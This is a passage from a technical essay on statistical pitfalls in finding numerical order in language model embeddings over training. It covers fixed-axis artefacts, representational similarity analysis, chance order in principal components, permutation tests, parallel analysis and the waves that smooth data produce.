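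Suppose ten digits have starting vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions and training changes nothing, so $a=1$ and $l_i=0$. The first term then runs from −4.5 for "0" to 4.5 for "9" in steps of 1. Dot products between different starting vectors have a standard deviation of 0.036, and their weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is small compared with the steps. The digits therefore fall in perfect order roughly nine times in ten, and their positions correlate with value at about 0.99, as would happen with any ten random vectors.

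Learning weakens the effect only slowly. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between $w$ and the same weighted sum of the starting vectors. If the learned parts are unrelated to numerical value, $\rho$ is about equal to the cosine between a number's final vector and its own starting vector. With $n$ numbers in $d$ dimensions, the step-0 projections typically correlate with value at

$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{n-2}{d\,\rho^2}}}.$$

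| $\rho$ | Ten digits | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

At $\rho=0.1$, the starting vector accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length of the final one, yet ten untrained digits still look ordered. With 1,000 numbers the correlations are lower, but even a correlation of 0.17 is more than five standard errors from zero. The effect also persists when training produces a real number line. If training adds a perfect line to the starting vectors, with consecutive digits spaced by the length of one starting vector, $\rho$ falls to 0.11 and the step-0 digits still correlate with value at 0.73.

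Principal components have the same weakness, even though PCA never uses the numbers' values. Each component is a weighted sum of the centred number vectors, with weights proportional to their scores on that component. If the final scores are in numerical order, the projections of the step-0 vectors onto that component will tend to be in order too.

Holding out numbers removes the artefact. One can fit the axis to the final vectors of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, with weights of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and then project 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 onto it. The axis then contains no copy of the projected digits' starting vectors, so the first term vanishes. In the case without learning, only trendless noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23 remains. If the held-out digits are in order at step 10,000 but not at step 0, training has produced an order that extends to digits the axis was not fitted to. Five digits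 fall in the right order by chance once in 120 attempts, so several hundred number tokens give a far stronger test.

Leaving out one digit at a time works less well. When a regression finds no signal, it predicts the average of its training values, so its predictions for the left-out digits fall as the true digit rises, from 5 for "0" to 4 for "9". Shuffling the labels exposes the fixed-axis artefact only if one refits the axis for every shuffle.

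### Representational similarity analysis over training

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between all pairs of vectors at a checkpoint with another set of distances for the same pairs. It doesn't need an axis, and sign flips, swaps and rotations don't affect it because they leave distances unchanged. Papadimitriou and Prince used it in two ways to follow the embeddings of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B.

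In hypothesis RSA, the second set of distances comes from outside the model. For example, two words are at distance 0 if they have the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. The researchers computed similar distances from Wiktionary tags and from VerbNet, which groups verbs by the kinds of arguments they take. For meaning, they used human ratings of word similarity and distances between GloVe vectors, an older type of word embedding. They measured agreement between the two sets of distances with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and repeated the calculation at every checkpoint they used.

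As a control, they kept the number and sizes of the VerbNet classes but filled the classes with random words. The correlation with the resulting matrix shows how much agreement a grouping can produce without linguistic content. The equivalent control for numbers is to shuffle their labels.

In Pythia, agreement with the meaning-based measures rose quickly, and for one set of human ratings it came close to its final level within 10,000 steps. Agreement with each of the three grammatical groupings peaked early and then settled at a lower level. Papadimitriou and Prince place the peak for linguistic structure at about 15 per cent of training, or roughly step 20,000. But agreement with the best-fitting matrix, which combined part of speech with Wiktionary tags, rose more steadily, and in OLMo agreement with part of speech kept rising after its initial jump.

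Individual embedding vectors continued to move substantially after step 20,000, and the pairs that drew closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The embeddings' agreement with differences in frequency rank increased gradually throughout training, so a slow increase in agreement with numerical order could be a frequency effect.

Convergence RSA compares the distances between a model's vectors at one checkpoint with the distances at its final checkpoint. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency. The top 100 words approached their final arrangement fastest, although each occurrence of a frequent word changed its vector less than an occurrence of a rarer word did. Most of the less frequent groups kept traces of their random start: the distances between their vectors at step 0 correlated with those at the end. This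 correlation was zero only for the top 100 words.

The fixed-axis artefact depends on these traces, and a correlation of zero doesn't rule them out. If the learned parts of the vectors are unrelated to the starting parts, the pairwise dot products at step 0 and at the end have a correlation of only $\rho^2$. At $\rho=0.1$ that is 0.01, which is too small to detect among 100 words. Projecting ten digits onto a fixed axis, however, would give a correlation of 0.70. The cosine between each number's final vector and its step-0 vector is a more sensitive check. For unrelated vectors, the average cosine over ten digits has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so an average of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

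Convergence RSA always reaches 1 at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned, so it can show when an arrangement settles but not what the arrangement is. Hypothesis RSA can identify the arrangement, and it is near zero at step 0 because the distances between embeddings are still random and unrelated to any hypothesis. But Papadimitriou and Prince tested whole words against linguistic hypotheses, and none of their matrices encodes the order of numbers. Their timing results show that embeddings can organise early, but they don't establish that number embeddings do.

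RSA is also poor at detecting a faint number line. In the earlier example of digits on a perfect line with a gap of 10 between odd and even, the second principal component correlated with value at 0.97. The distances between the same vectors correlated with $|i-j|$ at only 0.23, because most of each distance came from the odd/even gap. RSA is therefore worth using alongside an axis fitted to some numbers and tested on others, which can find an arrangement that doesn't dominate the distances.

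### When explained variance shifts for every token

Explained variance can also be misleading when plotted over training, because a number line's share of the variance can grow without the line getting stronger. If the line stays the same and the total variance halves, its share doubles, for example from 5 to 10 per cent. The overall geometry of a model does change on this scale during training.

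Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. If $p_i$ is the share of variance in component $i$, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Nine equal components give an effective rank of 9. The effective rank is 5.0 if one component holds 56 per cent and the other eight hold 5.5 per cent each, as in the earlier example of a number line with private parts of length 3.

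Li and colleagues took the last hidden state of each of 15,000 text passages at successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The effective rank of these states collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout. They found the same sequence in intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the larger OLMo 2 model showed signs of a further expansion and compression late in training.

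Experiments with simplified models suggest that this sequence does not depend on numbers. The preprint version of *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reproduces it in a small linear classifier trained with the usual language-modelling loss. The final compression appeared only when some classes were more frequent than others and the classes outnumbered the dimensions. Both conditions hold for ordinary language models.

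The measurements cover hidden states for ordinary text, so digit embeddings may not pass through the same phases at the same steps. Still, they show why a rising share of variance needs a comparison. One can compute the same share for a set of ordinary words at every checkpoint, and plot the absolute variance along the number line as well as its share. If the leading component grows as much for nouns as for numbers, its growth isn't evidence of structure specific to numbers.

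A structure may still be useful after its share of the variance falls. In the same preprint, removing the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's representations left its accuracy on science questions practically unchanged (0.838 before, 0.849 after), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225.

### Dating an onset

Checkpoints limit how precisely anyone can date a change. If a number line is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 5,000, it formed between those steps, and a report should give that interval. Sawmya and colleagues used no checkpoints between those two, so the first increase they report, at step 5,000, could have happened up to 4,000 steps earlier. Early checkpoints should be spaced by a constant ratio, as Pythia's are up to step 512, rather than by a fixed number of steps, because the vectors change fastest early in training. It makes sense to measure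 widely spaced checkpoints first and then every available checkpoint around the change.

"Onset" also needs a definition. In *PolyPythias*, probe accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000 for most tasks, so two researchers could report onset steps for the same curve that differ by a factor of ten. Onset could be defined as the first checkpoint at which the held-out correlation exceeds 95 per cent of the results from shuffled labels and stays above that level for the next two checkpoints. It could also be defined as the first checkpoint that reaches half the final value. The second rule gives a date even for a curve that is entirely noise, so it makes sense only after a separate test has shown that the final structure is real.

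The rule for identifying onset has to be fixed before looking at the curves. With 154 checkpoints and a 5 per cent threshold, about eight checkpoints will exceed the threshold by chance, and someone who picks the onset by eye can choose among them. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a chance arrangement can persist through dozens of them. Requiring three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold therefore doesn't rule out false onsets, though it would nearly eliminate them if checkpoints were independent. Because the weights change gradually, the path of a single vector through training can also look like a meaningful curve, as a later section explains.

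### Repeated seeds

Independent training runs help test whether an apparent onset is due to chance, which neighbouring checkpoints can't do. *PolyPythias* has ten runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different random starting weights and differently composed batches. If a run has a 5 per cent probability of satisfying an onset rule by chance, three or more runs will do so in only about one in 90 sets of ten runs.

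The runs also show that a date from a single run can be more reliable for one model than for another. The researchers divided training into stages using summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first change of stage came at about step 2,000, with no variation between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even after the researchers excluded the only two outliers in accuracy among the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. These stages describe the weights as a whole, so the timing of number structure may vary more or less than the timing of the stages.

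Runs with different seeds start from different random vectors, so the direction of a number line in one run can't be matched to a direction in another, and comparisons should use the numbers' scores or distances instead. Onsets should be dated separately for each run and reported with their spread. If ten runs each acquire a number line abruptly, but at different steps between 1,000 and 10,000, their average curve rises gradually, unlike the curve of any single run.

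Comparing seeds doesn't catch every error. The fixed-axis artefact recurs in each run because each run's own starting vectors leave traces. Frequency patterns recur too, because all ten runs train on the same collection of text. Because *PolyPythias* varies the starting weights together with the batches, its runs can't show which of the two causes a difference in timing.

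## Chance order in low-variance components

It makes sense to check more than the first principal component, since a number line can lie in a lower-ranked one, as in the earlier examples. But each extra component checked makes it more likely that random vectors will appear in numerical order by chance. The risk is greatest among low-variance components, whose explained variance is no larger than expected by chance.

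### What ten random vectors give

In a step-0 model, the ten digit embeddings are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so all 45 distances between them are almost the same. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) studies a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions grows. Unless a few directions have far more variance than the rest, the points approach the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. A regular simplex has no preferred axis, so the components tend towards equal variance and the choice among them becomes arbitrary.

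The nine components of ten random digit vectors each hold about 11 per cent of the variance, give or take two points. The first component of a step-0 model is the one that happens to be slightly larger than the others.

The digits' values always correlate with some of these components. Let $\hat y$ be the list of the ten values, centred and scaled to length 1, and let $u_k$ be the list of the ten scores on component $k$, also scaled to length 1. The correlation between value and component $k$ is then $r_k=\hat y\cdot u_k$. The nine lists $u_k$ are perpendicular and each sums to zero, so together they span every list of ten numbers that sums to zero, including $\hat y$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

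$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} r_k^2=\sum_{k=1}^{9}(\hat y\cdot u_k)^2=\lVert\hat y\rVert^2=1 .$$

This holds for trained and random vectors alike, and for any other label, such as the alphabetical rank of the digits' English names. The presence of numerical value in the components is therefore uninformative, but its concentration in a few of them can be informative. If a perfect number line forms its own component, that component's squared correlation with numerical value is 1 and the other eight are 0. For random vectors, the nine squared correlations average 1/9, equivalent to a correlation of 0.33, but they are rarely equal. In half of all random sets, the strongest correlation is at least 0.62 in absolute value.

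The identity also explains why numerical order often appears in low-variance components. If a trained model's leading components separate odd from even numbers, or track some other property unrelated to size, their squared correlations with value are close to zero, so the remaining components must account for nearly all of the sum.

### The cost of looking at many components

A University of Washington table of critical values for Spearman's rank correlation gives 0.648 for ten points at the 5 per cent level. A researcher who chose one component in advance and found a rank correlation of 0.65 could call it significant. If the researcher looked at all nine and picked the best, the probability that at least one would pass by chance is

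$$1-0.95^9\approx 0.37,$$

if the nine tests are independent. They aren't quite independent, because the squared correlations have to sum to 1, so weak correlations on some components force stronger ones on others. This raises the probability. For the ordinary correlation, which has a limit of 0.632, it is about 45 per cent.

To bring the probability back to 5 per cent, the limit for the best of nine components has to rise to 0.80. At most one component can exceed that limit, because the squares of the components' correlations with value can't sum to more than 1, and two correlations above 0.71 would take the sum past 1. The probability that any of the nine exceeds the limit is therefore the sum of their individual probabilities.

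Researchers rarely vary only the number of components. They may also try values and their logarithms, leave out zero, switch between input and output embeddings, or go through the layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that such a search can find correlations even in a model that has learned nothing. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. For the 2025 paper, researchers passed 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, averaged the hidden states of each review, and correlated every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some components were significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a correction would remove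 these results.

Testing at every checkpoint creates many more chances for a false positive. Nine components at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints give 1,386 correlations, of which about 69 will pass a 5 per cent test on average if there is no structure. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so these false positives tend to occur at several checkpoints in a row. The probability of at least one during training would stay at 45 per cent if the vectors never changed, and would be practically 100 per cent if every checkpoint were independent. The true probability is between the two and depends on how quickly the vectors change, so no standard formula gives it.

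### Number lines too faint for PCA

Ignoring all low-variance components would be a mistake too, because they can hold a real number line. Suppose that the vector for digit $i$ is

$$x_i=a\,i\,e+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $e$ is a direction of length 1, $a$ is the distance between consecutive digits along it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with a variance of 1 in each of 768 dimensions. The values 0 to 9 have a variance of 9.17, so the number line has a variance of $9.17a^2$. The noise has a total variance of 768.

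*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard result for how strong a single signal direction must be for PCA to find it in $p$ dimensions with $n$ samples. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the signal's variance must exceed $\sqrt{p/n}$. In the limit of large $p$ and $n$, the first component partly aligns with the signal direction above this threshold and is unrelated to it below. Centring leaves nine effective samples from the ten digits, so the threshold here is $\sqrt{768/9}\approx 9.2$, which corresponds to $a\approx 1$.

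That result assumes the samples are random draws, but the digits' values are fixed. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) covers fixed signals, and its formula gives the same threshold. It also predicts how well the scores on the first component follow the signal. The table applies these formulas to four slopes.

| Slope $a$ | Number line's share of variance | First component's share | Correlation of scores with value | Cosine between component and $e$ |
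|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 14% | chance level | chance level |
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 14% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 9.7% | 20% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

When the slope is 0.5, the digits do lie along a number line, but PCA on ten digits can't find it, whereas at a slope of 3 PCA recovers it almost perfectly. At slopes in between, the first component can put the digits in good order while explaining hardly more variance than it would for random vectors. A low share of variance is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an ordered component.

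The last two columns differ because a component fitted to ten digits also absorbs some of each digit's noise. At a slope of 3, the component's scores correlate with the digits' values at 0.99, yet the component points 46 degrees away from the true number line. The absorbed noise also explains the extra variance, since the component captures the number line's share of about 10 per cent plus roughly a ninth of the noise.

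These formulas are large-sample results, and nine is a small sample. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that there is no sharp threshold when the numbers of samples and dimensions are fixed. Instead, the first component becomes more likely to lose its relation to the signal as the noise grows. Near a slope of 1, PCA will find the number line in some training runs and miss it in others. A line that seems to appear between two checkpoints may therefore have been there earlier at a slightly smaller slope.

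The formulas also assume noise of equal variance in every direction, which trained embeddings don't have. Nadakuditi (2013), in *When are the most informative components for inference also the principal components?*, shows that looking at the leading components first is justified when the noise is equal and independent, but may not be with other kinds of noise. In one simulation, a tenth of the columns of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix had 20 times the noise variance of the rest. The noise components split into a high-variance group and a low-variance group, and the signal's component fell in the gap between them. The usual rule counts components from the top and stops at the first that noise could explain, so it would have detected no signal.

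Correlated noise can have a similar effect. If the variances of neighbouring noise components are far enough apart, a lower component can follow a signal closely even when the top components look normal. Many language models have oversized coordinates, which makes this plausible for number vectors, particularly in hidden states. An ordered component in the middle of the ranking may therefore be a real number line, but we can't tell from its rank alone.

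### Shuffling the labels

The first test to run is a permutation test that repeats the whole search. One assigns the labels 0 to 9 to the ten vectors at random, computes the correlation for every component, and keeps the highest. A thousand shuffles give a distribution to compare with the real maximum. If the original search also covered logarithms, several layers or several checkpoints, each shuffle has to include them. The components don't need refitting, because PCA doesn't use the labels.

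The same shuffle must apply to all checkpoints. A chance arrangement that persists through dozens of checkpoints in the real data then also persists in the shuffled data, so the comparison accounts for the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints without having to estimate it. Reshuffling at each checkpoint would break up long runs of order in the shuffled data, making such a run in the real data look far more surprising than it is.

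The p-value is calculated as in the Mantel test above, with 1 added to both counts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this addition keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. The number of shuffles only limits how small the p-value can get, with a minimum of 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

A low p-value rules out the explanation that the best of many components matched the labels by chance, but, as with the Mantel test, token frequency or another confound could still explain the match. With only ten digits, a high p-value is weak evidence that there is no number line, because the test would nearly always miss one with a slope of 0.5.

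Shuffling the labels can't show whether a component explains an unusually large share of the variance either, because explained variance doesn't depend on the labels. Testing this requires a comparison with other vectors.

### Untrained models and matched tokens

For token embeddings, the theory above predicts what the step-0 model will show, so this baseline mainly checks the code. If the first component of the step-0 digits holds 40 per cent of the variance, something is wrong with the centring, the choice of rows or the initialisation. A single step-0 model gives only one draw from a wide distribution. One model may have a best correlation of 0.45 and another 0.75, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.75 between step 0 and step 3,000 could be luck. Generating a thousand sets of random vectors takes almost no compute and gives the whole distribution to compare against.

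*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* makes this comparison within a single model. The researchers copied 256 token embeddings from a model trained on an easier version of the task and initialised the others randomly. In a plot of the first two components, the copied embeddings were already organised at step 0 and changed only slightly over 100,000 steps. The random ones had no visible structure at first but gradually aligned with the copied ones. The projection method alone therefore can't explain the final arrangement, though the plot doesn't measure how strong the change is compared with chance.

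The untrained baseline is more useful for hidden states, because random layers still pass on information about the tokens they receive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. A probe for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the same probe on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

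A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, separated the effect of the embeddings from that of the layers. The researchers trained regressions to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. When the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised all the layers above them, the $R^2$ at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored higher, so training the layers had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

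A fully random model shows whether numerical order appears without any training, while random layers on top of trained embeddings show whether training the layers adds order beyond what the embeddings provide. The difference matters when a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, because the untrained hidden states for 47 and 48 can be similar just because both numbers contain a "4", and a regression can use that similarity to recover numerical order.

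Neither baseline shows what training does to tokens in general. Training pulls frequent tokens in common directions, so the components of any ten trained vectors may become unequal. Ten letters are a natural matched control, since they are also single characters and common in text. If the first component of the digits holds 25 per cent of the variance at step 3,000 and that of the letters holds 24 per cent, the digits' share is not evidence of numerical structure. It's better to draw many sets of ten letters than one, and to centre each set on its own average.

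Letters also have an order, which a model could learn from lists and labelled options. If the letters A to J line up alphabetically as closely as the digits line up numerically, the model may represent position in a familiar sequence rather than quantity. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that letter strings tracked their assigned values almost as well as numbers did in some models, which shows how much such a control can weaken the evidence for numerical structure. But no set of letters matches the digits in every respect. Digits occur in dates, prices and page numbers, and a difference between digits and letters could come from those contexts.

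### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis tests whether a component has more variance than expected by chance. Horn (1965) proposed it for psychological tests in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*. Researchers were using a rule associated with Henry Kaiser, which scaled every variable to a variance of 1 and kept each component with a variance (eigenvalue) above 1. Horn objected that sampling error pushes some components above 1 even when the variables are unrelated. He suggested generating random data of the same size and using the variances of its components as the standard instead of 1.

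A Psychometrika retrospective describes Horn's example, in which 297 people took 65 ability tests. Kaiser's rule kept 16 components and Horn's method kept 9. Kaiser's rule would be useless for ten digit embeddings. If each of the 768 coordinates has a variance of 1, the nine components have an average variance of 85, so all nine would normally exceed the rule's cutoff of 1.

Horn compared each component with the average from random data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the stricter modern practice, which compares the first component with the 95th percentile of the first random component, then the second with the 95th percentile of the second random component, and so on until one fails. The widely used version in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) needs no assumption about how the random values are distributed. It shuffles the entries within each column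 separately. For the digit table, it assigns the ten values of coordinate 1 to the ten digits in one random order, those of coordinate 2 in another, and so on. Every coordinate keeps its variance, but any pattern shared between coordinates disappears. A component that consists of one oversized coordinate therefore fails, because it is just as large in the shuffled data.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the method to a small table of AI models' benchmark scores. With six benchmarks, the second component had an eigenvalue of 1.49, enough to keep it under Kaiser's rule, but the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 1.92. The paper therefore kept only the first component. It could not run the test on a group with only four models and four benchmarks.

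Parallel analysis also reduces the number of components to test. If only two components of the digit embeddings pass, testing just those two has about a 10 per cent probability of a false positive at the 5 per cent level, compared with 45 per cent for all nine. However, the search will miss a faint number line in the other seven.

A strong component can also hide a weaker one, a problem known as shadowing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals for this reason. Suppose a gap between odd and even digits, spread over many coordinates, accounts for 50 per cent of the variance and a number line for 10 per cent. The number line clearly stands out from the other seven components, which average under 6 per cent. But shuffling the columns spreads the odd/even variance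 over all nine components, so the second random component gets about 12 per cent and the number line fails the test. The remedy is to remove each accepted component from the data before testing the next. Without the odd/even component, the number line accounts for 20 per cent of the remaining variance, well above the roughly 13 per cent expected from random data.

Parallel analysis keeps too many components more often than too few. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites a 1986 comparison of five methods on simulated data, in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate but about 65 per cent of its errors came from keeping too many. The method tests only variance and never uses the numbers' values, so even a correctly kept component may separate zero from the other digits or follow token frequency rather than order the numbers by value.

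### More numbers and held-out numbers

Including more numbers is the most effective way to reduce chance order, if the tokeniser has enough number tokens. The table gives the absolute correlations that random vectors in 768 dimensions produce.

| Numbers | Components | 5% limit for one component chosen in advance | Best component, median | Best component, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
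| 100 | 99 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A thousand numbers give 85 times as many components to search as ten digits, but the highest correlation with value that arises by chance falls from about 0.62 to 0.10. A component with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable for ten digits but practically impossible by chance for a thousand numbers.

More numbers also lower the detection threshold. The number line with a slope of 0.5 has a variance of 2.3, far below the threshold of 9.2 for ten digits. A longer number line with the same total variance would reach the threshold at about 150 numbers. With a thousand numbers, the scores on the first component would correlate with value at about 0.77.

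A significant result from the larger set can still be unimportant. With a thousand numbers, a correlation of 0.15 passes the test, but that component accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in value. Longer ranges also include numbers with different lengths and very different frequencies, and these differences can themselves create order. The test can't be run on the embeddings of a model that splits every number into digits, so one has to use hidden states instead, with an untrained model for comparison.

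Testing on held-out numbers avoids the need to correct for searching many components. A researcher can run PCA on half of the numbers, pick the component that best follows their values, and fix its sign so that scores rise with value. Projecting the other half onto that component then gives a single test, however many components were searched. With a thousand number tokens, a correlation of only about 0.09 between score and value across the 500 held-out numbers is significant at the 5 per cent level.

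With only ten digits, the earlier split into even and odd digits gives a rougher version of this test. For a number line with a slope of 3, the formulas above predict a cosine of only about 0.56 between the line and a component fitted to the even digits. The odd digits' projections should still correlate with value at about 0.98, because their noise did not affect the fitted component.

Success on held-out numbers rules out a component that fits only noise in the numbers used to define it, but not one that tracks frequency, which also changes in a regular way between neighbouring numbers. If every second number is held out, each one lies between two numbers that helped to define the component, so any smooth arrangement will pass, including the waves and arches of the next section. Fitting the component to 0 to 699 and testing it on 700 to 999 is a harder test, because the order has to continue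 beyond the fitted range. A real but compressed number line may do poorly on this test, because its largest numbers lie close together.

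## Waves and arches that smooth data produce

If each number's vector resembles its neighbours' vectors and the resemblance fades with distance, the first principal component usually puts the numbers in order. The second and third follow regular waves, and plots of one component against another show arches, loops and coils. Smoothness alone produces these patterns, so they are not evidence of further structure. The problem is well known in neuroscience, where a 2023 paper by Shinn named such waves phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that Shinn found them in signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or slightly shifted relative to one another.

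### Why the components are waves

The scores on a principal component form an eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between the centred vectors. Multiplying the matrix by this list of scores returns the same list times a constant, and the constant is proportional to the component's variance. Suppose that the dot product of numbers $i$ and $j$ is $c(i-j)$, so that it depends only on how far apart they are. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave of frequency $\omega$ gives

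$$\sum_\Delta c(\Delta)\cos\big(\omega(i+\Delta)\big)=\Big[\sum_\Delta c(\Delta)\cos\omega\Delta\Big]\cos\omega i .$$

The sine terms cancel because $c(\Delta)=c(-\Delta)$. The factor in brackets only rescales the wave, so the wave is a component. If similarity fades gradually, this factor is largest for slow waves, because near neighbours in a fast wave have opposite signs and their contributions cancel. PCA ranks components by variance, so the slowest wave comes first.

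The waves are exact for a closed cycle, such as the months of the year. In a sequence with two ends, the sum has fewer terms near each end, so the waves are only approximate, and the length of the sequence determines which ones fit.

### The random walk

A random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, produces these waves with no pattern behind it. In many dimensions the steps are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components of a long walk. At step $t$ of $n$, the score on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

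$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The result applies to ten digits almost as well as to a long walk. In the arrangement described earlier, each digit differs from the previous one by an equal step in a new direction, which is what a random walk in 768 dimensions looks like. The last column of the table gives the exact shares for that arrangement.

| Component | Cycles over the sequence | Share, long walk | Share, ten digits |
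|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 61% | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 1½ | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

The first component is half a wave, which runs steadily from one end of the sequence to the other. Because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a parabolic arch. Other pairs trace Lissajous curves, the figures drawn by two oscillations at right angles. The second and third components form a loop that crosses itself once, so a three-dimensional plot of the first three looks like one coil of a helix.

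Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. The step distribution hardly matters, as long as the variance is finite and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post, shows the pattern appearing as dimensions are added. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random when plotted on its first two principal components, but one in 500 dimensions follows a smooth curve from left to right.

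### What is real in an arch

In the ten-digit example, the first component correlates with digit value at 0.99. This order is also present in the full space, where "3" is closer to "4" than to "9". The bend is present there too, since "0" and "9" are only three times as far apart as "0" and "1", and on a straight line they would be nine times as far apart.

The second component is a harmonic, a faster wave along the same continuum. It correlates at over 0.99 with a digit's distance from 4.5, but this does not show that the model also represents how extreme a digit is. The wave's turning point depends on the choice of numbers, lying between 4 and 5 for the digits, near 50 for the numbers up to 99 and near 500 for those up to 999.

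Shuffling the labels can't expose the mistake, because it destroys the smoothness along with the order. The test compares the vectors with an unordered set, and these vectors are ordered, so both components would easily and correctly pass. A reader commenting on *The purposeful drunkard* proposes what amounts to parallel analysis, but a random walk would pass that too.

Harmonics can still be useful to a model or a probe. Along a long walk, the first component accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in position. The second adds nothing to a linear prediction of position, and the third adds 1.2 percentage points by straightening the flattened ends of the first wave. But it is a mistake to count the components as separate features, because together they describe one curve.

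### Why text produces smooth sequences

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the waves to how often words occur near each other. Relative to chance, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, not on where they fall in the year, a property they call translation symmetry. For models such as word2vec, which learn word vectors from these pair counts alone, they prove that this symmetry makes the vectors vary as waves along their principal components.

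The months form a closed cycle, so the waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of equal variance, and the first pair draws a circle. Historical years have two ends. Each wave then occurs only once, and the first two components draw an open arch. In both cases, co-occurrence falls off roughly as $\exp(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ sets how far the similarity reaches. The predicted variance of a wave with frequency $k$ is proportional to

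$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2k^2},$$

which approaches the $1/k^2$ of the random walk when $\sigma$ is large. The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

The arrangement does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of a 25,000-word vocabulary and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with the ambiguous "May" left out. Their links to the many seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to restore the circle.

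Number lines are one of the paper's examples of a continuum with two ends, but its main experiments cover months, years and US states. The explanation is plausible for numbers but needs to be tested on them separately. The symmetry allows some numbers to be more frequent than others, but it requires that, after adjusting for frequency, 10 and 20 appear together no more often than 11 and 21 do. Text with many round numbers probably violates this. If the explanation holds for numbers, a model can form a smooth number line without learning arithmetic, using only statistics on which numbers appear in similar contexts.

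Their formulas also show that even the first component can fail to order the numbers when only nearby numbers are similar. For the numbers 0 to 100 with $\sigma=25$, the first three components hold about 35, 20 and 11 per cent of the variance. The first component's scores increase with value only between about 16 and 84 and decrease elsewhere, yet they still correlate with value at 0.96. In a plot of the first two components, the ends of the arch curl inwards to form a horseshoe.

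The horseshoe that Wennberg and Henter found for 0 to 100 in ALBERT is therefore good evidence that neighbouring numbers had similar vectors, but weak evidence for anything more. Curling may also explain why zero and twenty, the ends of their shorter range, were out of place.

### Telling harmonics from separate features

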